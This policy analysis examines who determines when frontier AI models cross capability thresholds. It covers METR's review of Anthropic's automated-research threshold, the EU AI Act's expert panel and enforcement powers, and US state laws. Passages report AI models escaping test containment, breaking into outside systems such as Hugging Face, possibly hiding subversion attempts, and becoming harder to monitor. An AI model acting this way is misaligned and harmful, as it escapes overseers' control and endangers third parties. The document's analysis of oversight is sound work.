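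Cotra wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Developers could then learn from each other's methods without making private deals with competitors. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from faster development than employees do, could join the debate over standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one and present its general approval as proof. Cotra gives METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as an example, although METR published its methods but not its prompts or code.

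Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the developer states specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case in the records would disprove this claim, but no number of clean records could fully prove it, because a model might have hidden its attempts. When claims are precise, evaluators can therefore reach a firm verdict against a developer even while the science is immature, but they need much better science to clear one.

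Cotra's objection also applies more strongly to some thresholds than to others. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network, readers could roughly understand what that meant. But Anthropic's automated-research threshold requires a comparison with how fast the company would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

But thresholds already trigger duties, and if an evaluator publishes its evidence without a verdict, the developer's own determination stands. A graded conclusion, like the Famine Review Committee's, would avoid this. METR gave a similar judgment in November, calling it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold. An evaluator can make that kind of judgment before the science is settled, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to act on it.

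## What happened when an outside evaluator checked Anthropic's threshold decision in 2026?

METR checked Anthropic's judgment about automated research twice in 2026, first in the spring and then, with far more inside information, between August and November. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, that judgment depends on whether the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic intends the threshold as an early warning, so a model can cross it while the risk of catastrophe is still low.

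### Sixteen colleagues and a missing answer

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that the risk from automated research in any field was therefore very low. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer rule out this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

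METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey could not support the conclusion. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 2% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. In the earlier example, society should want a declaration whenever the probability of a crossing is above 10%. Even sixteen sincere answers of "Unlikely" would not have shown whether the staff put the probability above or below 10%.

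The wording may also have pushed people towards a reassuring answer. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was a main input on whether to rule the next danger level in or out, and headed the key table with a request for capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people still chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic wrote to them and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had changed their minds on reflection. METR, which saw only summaries of these exchanges, had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic singled out the people whose answers implied more risk, so it was less likely to contact anyone who had misread the question in the other direction.

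Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct the passage and dropped the objection from its updated review. One answer in sixteen would not have changed the conclusion, but no outsider could have found the mistake by reading the Risk Report. METR learned of it only because Anthropic supplied the details in correspondence.

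METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the original Risk Report. METR had tested the model itself, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Based on the Risk Report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR also thought Anthropic had ruled out too little. Research could speed up enormously without being fully automated, for example if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction. METR recommended that Anthropic track earlier signs of such a speedup, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power. By August the debate had shifted from whether AI could replace researchers to how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

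### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, noted that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests were no longer very informative.

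In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. The company's central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and it argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

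A company can sincerely write "not yet" if its best estimate is slightly below 2 and it suspects that estimate is too high. But "not yet by a factor of 2" is equally true of 1.97 and 1.2, so readers of the public version could not know that Anthropic itself considered a crossing plausible. This is the general problem with a developer's negative findings.

Finding this gap required only access to the private report, which contained the figures behind the 1.97. METR had roughly that much access when it reviewed a different section of the report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal report alone, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. A similar review of the section on automated research would probably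 have shown that the public and private versions differed, but working out which was closer to the truth required much more.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR began that work on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced its embedded team, and finished on 29 October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores, training measurements, headcount, computing use and staff surveys. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic also shared its forecasts for a future model.

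Some of the most useful records were the dates when most of Anthropic's employees got access to unreleased models. METR could use those dates to place internal models on the same timeline as public ones. An outsider who watches only product launches may learn about a new level of ability months after the company has started using it for research.

METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them and could not check whether Anthropic's elicitation had brought out their full ability.

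### Measuring a change of speed

The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes from the AECI. This is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into a single score. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

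A ratio like this is sensitive to errors in the earlier period. If the true early rate in the example was 9 points a year instead of 10, the acceleration is 2.1, and if it was 11, the acceleration is 1.7. An error of one point a year can therefore move the result across the threshold. This is a concern in Anthropic's case because the company's relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

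The interval also covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumptions needed to put scores on easy and hard tasks on one scale. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
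|---|---|
| Leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |

METR offered two explanations for the much lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so that comparing them with other companies' models understates their progress.

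Without the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, an evaluator would have had a weaker case that the threshold had been crossed. Mowshowitz explains that, from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then carried on at the old pace. The scores of newer, unreleased models made a lasting change of pace more plausible. They also raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in a system card that Anthropic had published for one of its smaller models.

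METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed, but not everyone. This conclusion is narrower than the threshold, which concerns AI progress as a whole. A model can get much better at problems with checkable answers without improving as quickly at choosing which experiment to run next.

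METR also used a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy. It compared the present rate of progress with the average over a 19-month period, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress in the example averaged 10 points a year but had once held at 12 for a sustained period, 19 points a year would be only about 1.6 times that faster rate.

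### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that the computing power Anthropic used to train its models had simply been growing faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to code, and that AI had let them try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

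Employees voting by emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model to show that the estimate could be consistent with a mere doubling of the pace of progress. Progress also comes from training on more computing power, so to double the overall pace, software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving software takes both researchers' labour and computing power to test their ideas. If these two inputs matter about equally, labour must rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra puts the figure today nearer to ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

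The computing power for those experiments is at the centre of a later challenge to METR's 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more computing power for tests. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

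If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles research compute, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so by this calculation AI directly contributes 46% of the increase when both double. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the extra compute is counted.

The argument is partly about what "because of AI" means. If Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power because AI had made them more productive, then AI was also indirectly responsible for what the extra computing power contributed. Whoever decides whether the threshold has been crossed could reasonably count that contribution or leave it out, and the policy's requirement that automation "plausibly" explain much of the doubling is loose enough to allow either.

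The choice can decide the result if the threshold literally requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without AI. Suppose progress is running at 2 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the rate would be 1.2, and 2 is only about 1.67 times that. The total would have to reach about 2.67 to count as a crossing. If AI accounted for only half of the increase, no speed would be enough. Even a company progressing at 10 times its old rate would be at 5.5 without AI, which is more than half its actual rate. Anthropic probably did not mean to write a threshold that works this way, but an outside body would have to settle the question before applying the rule.

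### An uncertain number and an exact threshold

Even if everyone agreed on the definitions and accepted the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, it would remain unclear whether the true figure was at least 2. If the uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability would be somewhere between 40% and 55%, depending on whether the curve centred on 1.9 or on the middle of the interval. To tell 1.97 from 2 with the same confidence, METR would need an interval about twenty times narrower, which normally takes about 400 times as much data when measurements are independent. Anthropic does not train nearly enough models to supply that much data.

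More time inside the company would therefore not have shown clearly whether the figure was above or below 2. The estimate can support a decision about whether to act, provided that someone has chosen how much doubt to tolerate. Suppose that worries about the choice of model and the role of AI halve the probability of a crossing, to between 20% and 28%. Society, whose cut-off in the earlier example was 10%, would still want a declaration, while a developer with a cut-off of 25% might well stay silent. Those cut-offs were invented, and Anthropic's threshold uses the words "observe or expect" without specifying how confident the company must be.

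METR gave its answer on 5 November in a review of the August report's section on automated research, published separately from its assessment on the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic had used the same word in private. On the evidence available, they disagreed less about the facts than about what the public should have been told in August.

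The next day Cotra, who had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted report, went further, concluding from METR's findings and the text of the policy that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. That conclusion is reasonable if METR's central estimates are right that the pace is about double and AI's share is well above half. But it treats the uncertain estimate of the pace as if it were exact, and it relies on METR's judgment of evidence that Cotra could not examine.

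### The missing evidence

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks to further acceleration and its reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

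Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended them in public, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In remarks that the Associated Press reported and Brinsa quotes, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

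There is a serious safety argument for withholding this information. If the danger is that AI research will speed up beyond anyone's control, publishing instructions for speeding it up could add to that danger. But information that would help a competitor go faster also earns Anthropic money, so an outsider cannot tell whether safety or commercial interest led to a particular cut. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

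That reliance is a bigger weakness than usual because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. A second evaluator with the same documents might have reached 1.5 or 2.5, but nobody outside can repeat the analysis to check. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all and suggested that Congress should subpoena the full report.

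### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its work. In the first days of November, Anthropic amended its prospectus to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems. It said at the same time that its current models had not crossed the threshold, according to *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026).

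On 9 November, after METR published, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it amended the prospectus again and announced that it had determined that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the system card deals with one model and the prospectus with where the company's research is heading.

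The policy already allowed Anthropic to declare a crossing based on either what it observed or what it expected. Anthropic based its finding on what it expected, which let it declare the crossing without conceding that it had been wrong in August. Its determination did not address METR's view that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

It is hard to know how much METR influenced the decision. Anthropic changed its wording from "may imminently" to "met" in about a week, and METR published its report partway through that period. But the first amendment came before the report was public. Anthropic had a right to redact the report, so it had presumably read a draft by then. It also had its own reasons to be candid, because American investors can sue over a materially misleading statement in a share offering.

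Anthropic had reasons both to declare that it had met the threshold and to avoid doing so. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core business plan is to have AI speed up AI research, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. An investor might therefore read "we have met this threshold" as a sign that the plan was working. This makes the declaration weaker evidence of self-restraint than it would be from a company that could only lose by making it.

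### What remained Anthropic's decision

Without METR's review, the public would have been told only "not yet by a factor of 2", with no sign that Anthropic privately considered a crossing plausible. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it gave a range for a number that the public August report had described only as less than 2. These were substantial corrections, and Anthropic cooperated with them despite some harm to its reputation.

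Anthropic still wrote the threshold, decided which requests for evidence to grant and which evidence readers could see, and chose when and on what grounds to declare the threshold crossed. It made that declaration almost four months after 15 July, when METR thinks a crossing was already plausible. If Anthropic had kept its "may imminently meet" wording, METR could have published another disagreement but could not have made the determination itself.

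Anthropic may also decide what the finding leads to. Its policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. But the company has declared the threshold met because of models it expects to build, and maintains that Mythos 5.2 has not met it. It is unclear whether any existing model triggers the review requirement, and the policy gives nobody outside Anthropic the authority to decide.

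## What can the European Union's AI Act bodies determine?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, already has the legal power to classify an AI model as risky enough to need extra safeguards, to demand access to it and to fine its developer. It exercises these powers through its AI Office. A panel of 60 outside experts advises the Commission and can send it a formal alert. But the EU's AI Act has only one broad threshold for the most advanced models. OpenAI still decides whether its models have reached its Critical level, and Anthropic still decides whether its models have reached its threshold for automated research.

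### One threshold for the whole model

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, apply to those that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable tests and benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

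The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold of 10^25. With 120 billion parameters, it takes about 1.08 × 10^25 and crosses the threshold. A developer can calculate this before training starts, and the result leaves little room for dispute. But computing power measures what went into a model, so a developer with better methods could build something dangerous below the threshold.

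*Recital 111*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. On a literal reading, a model that could do in December what the best models did in June might not qualify, although it would be as useful to an attacker as those models were in June. The computing presumption would probably still apply to it.

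Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission then decides whether the developer has supported that argument well enough (EY, 2025). Commission guidelines require the argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

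The Act reverses the usual burden of proof by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has crossed the threshold until the company persuades a public body otherwise. Under a company's own safety framework, its finding of "not crossed" takes effect immediately. In the earlier example, a developer that put the probability of a crossing at 20% would stay silent although society would want a declaration. A presumption produces that declaration even if no one agrees on the probability.

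The Commission has to justify designating a model that falls below the Act's compute threshold. It can designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from the expert panel, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. These cover the model's size, such as its number of parameters and amount of training data, and its ability, including benchmark results, autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission also considers how many people and businesses use the model, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A widely used model of ordinary ability could therefore qualify, so a designation would not always show that a model was unusually capable.

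### Sixty experts and their alert

The Commission appointed the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, after an open call for applicants the previous summer. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Miles Brundage, who led the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal. Most members work at universities. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, as its chair.

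The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and none of these countries may have more than three. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish a declaration of interests. An earlier draft would have required members to have no conflicts of interest at all, but the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025).

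The narrower rule covers contracts between a provider and the expert, and it is unclear whether a contract with the expert's organisation counts. This question arises for Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member who co-founded Apollo Research, which has an agreement to evaluate OpenAI from the inside. A strict reading would exclude from the panel some of the few people who have examined frontier models closely. The Commission applies a broader test when it appoints someone to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must then consider shared staff, resources and management, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

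The panel's main power is the "qualified alert". It may send one when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 90*. Suspicion is a low standard, close to the "cannot rule out" on which OpenAI first acted over Astra. But an alert needs a majority of all members, 31 of 60, so it would fail if only 30 replied, even if all 30 were in favour. The panel can relax this rule through its own procedures, for example by treating silence as agreement.

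Once an alert is complete, the AI Office must assess it and decide within two weeks whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request safeguards. The Office can ask for more information before the two weeks start. If it decides to do nothing, it closes the alert. The Office must give the panel reasons when it refuses to obtain information for the panel, but the rules don't require it to give reasons when it closes an alert.

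### How the arrangement compares with WHO's

In both systems, experts advise and an official decides. The EU's experts have more power to start the process, but less assurance that anyone outside will learn of their advice.

| Question | WHO emergency | EU systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts? | Director-General, for each event | Commission, for two-year renewable terms |
| Who can start the process? | Director-General | Commission, or a majority of the panel |
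| Who makes the finding? | Director-General | Commission |
| Can the official act without the experts' support? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a deadline for answering the experts? | No | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| Who learns the experts' view? | All member states | The AI Office; no explicit duty to publish an alert |
| What follows from a finding? | Advice that states may ignore | Legal duties, with fines |

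During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, WHO's committee could not give its view until the Director-General convened it. The EU panel can send an alert without being asked, which removes that cause of delay.

The panel still depends on the AI Office for access to a developer's private documents. At least a third of the panel must support a request, and the Office may refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate. If the Office grants it, only the member leading the task and the designated contributors see the documents. The panel could base an alert on public evidence, such as AISI's test of the Astra models. It would have had much more trouble basing one on Anthropic's August Risk Report, because the reason for suspicion was in the private version.

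Lack of pay may also discourage panel members from preparing alerts on their own initiative. The Commission pays them for tasks that the AI Office has requested, but the rules do not provide a fee for alerts that members initiate themselves. A professor with a full-time job would have to investigate a frontier developer in their spare time and then persuade 30 colleagues. The Office and another Commission department also run the panel's secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure.

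### Has anyone used these procedures?

No alert appears in the Commission's public accounts of the panel's work up to late November 2026, but the panel could have issued one privately, since its members have a duty of confidentiality. There is also no clear public record of the Commission designating a model as having systemic risk, but the leading developers' models wouldn't need designation, because they almost certainly exceed 10^25 training operations and so fall into that class automatically.

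The missing alerts are more disappointing given the Commission's original plan. In *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models from August 2025 until its full powers began a year later. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

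Since then the panel has mostly advised. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped human control, the difficulty of monitoring newer models, and AI systems that improve themselves. It then contributed questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November the members met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of their initial work on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That pace is reasonable for a new advisory committee, but OpenAI took less than four weeks to find that Astra might be Critical, confirm it and release the model.

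### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test models, require corrective measures and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The maximum fine for a company with €30 billion in turnover would be €900 million.

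A developer can also be fined for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. The Commission could demand the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report if it had reason to check whether Anthropic was meeting its duties under the Act. METR saw that version only because Anthropic agreed to share it.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if documents have not settled the matter, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may use its own staff or appoint outside experts, including members of the panel.

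Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, the European Commission can demand a model's weights (its learned parameters), its source code and the same access that employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, so that the developer cannot learn which tests its model is about to face. The developer may object that an outside expert is not independent, but it cannot choose the replacement. The Commission had none of these powers when it first sought access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and it had to wait.

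Once an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the developer reduce the risk. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine. This is the closest European law comes to an outside determination about a specific dangerous ability. The Commission could test a model's hacking skills, find them alarming and require stronger safeguards, even if the developer's own framework did not call for them.

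In an emergency, the Commission can block a model from the market before it has formally opened a case. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that appears to show the developer has broken the Act. A worrying test result alone would not be enough, so if a developer followed every rule and still produced a model more dangerous than expected, the Commission would have to use the slower route through an evaluation.

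### The thresholds that remain with developers

The Act's classification would not have distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra, because both are almost certainly systemic-risk models. Astra could break into a hardened network and Sol failed every time, which is the kind of difference that OpenAI's High and Critical grades are meant to capture. The Commission can change the computing threshold and add benchmarks without new legislation, but all systemic-risk models would still be in one class with the same duties.

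Those duties include testing the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes how a developer can meet them. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused.

Under the Code, each developer defines its own "risk tiers" in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer then decides which tier the model is in and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and reports its reasoning to the AI Office. In effect, developers comply with European law through their own safety frameworks and, as under those frameworks, make the first determination that a model has crossed a threshold.

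The Code requires a developer to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests, with two exceptions. The developer does not need them if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

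Both exceptions weaken the check on negative findings. A developer that believes its new model is no more dangerous than the last can skip, on that basis, the outside test most likely to prove it wrong. The AI Office can challenge the decision to skip the test afterwards, but the model may already be on sale. Even when outsiders test a model, they do not make the final decision under the Code. They supply evidence for the developer's assessment, much as AISI did for OpenAI's.

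In an open letter to EU leaders, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They are right to include computing power, because even the presumption at 10^25 operations relies on a figure from the developer's own records.

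Anthropic's automated-research threshold fits the Act least well. It concerns the pace of progress at a company, which may depend on several models and on staff and hardware, whereas the Commission classifies one model at a time. The Commission could still ask whether Anthropic had properly assessed the risk that its models would speed up research beyond human control. But it would be judging the quality of the assessment, and Anthropic could pass even if a better-informed observer thought it had crossed the threshold months earlier.

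### The first cases

The Commission first used its powers to ask about AI agents that had escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. It asked them to list every case in which a model had escaped containment, and to say whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

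Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), but Bloomberg did not name Google as a target.

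The Act does not cover models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. Some lawyers doubt this because the models were in testing when they escaped.

The answer matters beyond these two cases because developers want to know before release whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a model that speeds up a company's research can be dangerous without ever going on sale. If the exemption is broad, the Commission's authority over Astra was doubtful until OpenAI released it. One argument against a broad reading is that the Act requires developers to notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen before training has finished.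 That requirement would be odd if the Commission had no power to examine the model.

In an investigation, the Commission would decide whether OpenAI and Anthropic had broken their duties, and it could fine them without finding that any model had crossed a capability threshold. The investigation could still establish how far the Commission's powers extend into a developer's internal testing. If the Commission fined a company for a careless assessment, other developers would have more reason to be careful when concluding that their own models had not crossed a threshold.

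### A regulator inside a government

The Commission does not depend on AI developers for money or access, and it can act against them without asking a national minister. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. Commissioners serve five-year terms, and the European Parliament can remove them only by dismissing the whole Commission. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which gives it a reason to keep careful evidence.

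But the Commission is also a political body that promotes the use of AI by European industry, negotiates trade with the United States, and is seeking an international agreement on AI. The AI Office is one of its departments and lacks the separate legal protection that the European Central Bank has. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, attended the panel's special meeting on escaped models. The same day Virkkunen said the EU's rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). An official who has publicly defended the rules may be slow to accept evidence that they have failed.

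Trade gives the Commission a reason to treat companies differently. Suppose it weighs the two possible errors as society does, with 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a missed crossing, but expects American retaliation worth 2 whenever it rules against an American developer. It will declare a crossing only if

9p > (1 − p) + 2,

which means p > 0.30. For a European developer with no powerful government behind it, the cut-off would stay at 0.10. The same evidence, at a probability of 0.20, would then produce a finding against the European company and none against the American one. (A commissioner who wanted to protect European AI companies would have the opposite bias.)

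There is some evidence that the United States has put pressure on the Commission and that the Commission has resisted it. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, despite President Trump's threats to retaliate against European rules on technology companies. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that the decision was on hold because the EU was waiting for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. A delay of days matters little in a competition case that has lasted years, but it would matter much more if a developer planned to release a dangerous model that week.

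The panel could make such a delay harder to hide, since its members have other careers and don't negotiate trade. But the Commission decides whether to renew their terms, and if it closes their alert, they cannot reveal confidential evidence. If the AI Office had to publish each alert and its reply, with confidential details removed, outsiders could see when the Commission had rejected its experts' warning.

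## Could American law create an independent determining body?

No American official can make a binding finding that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold. Congress could create that power by statute, and several proposals move in that direction. But in June 2026 the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies, so Congress can probably either make a federal body's findings binding on developers or protect its members from dismissal by the president, but not both.

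### What three state laws leave to the developer

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York 72 hours. DLA Piper (2026) describes the laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audits.

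| Law | Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold? | Required outside check |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developer | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developer | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developer | Annual audit from 2028 |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses its models against them. The state doesn't set the thresholds or review the results. The law firm Akerman noted that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework. Their attorneys general can seek penalties, but they would first have to learn of a violation.

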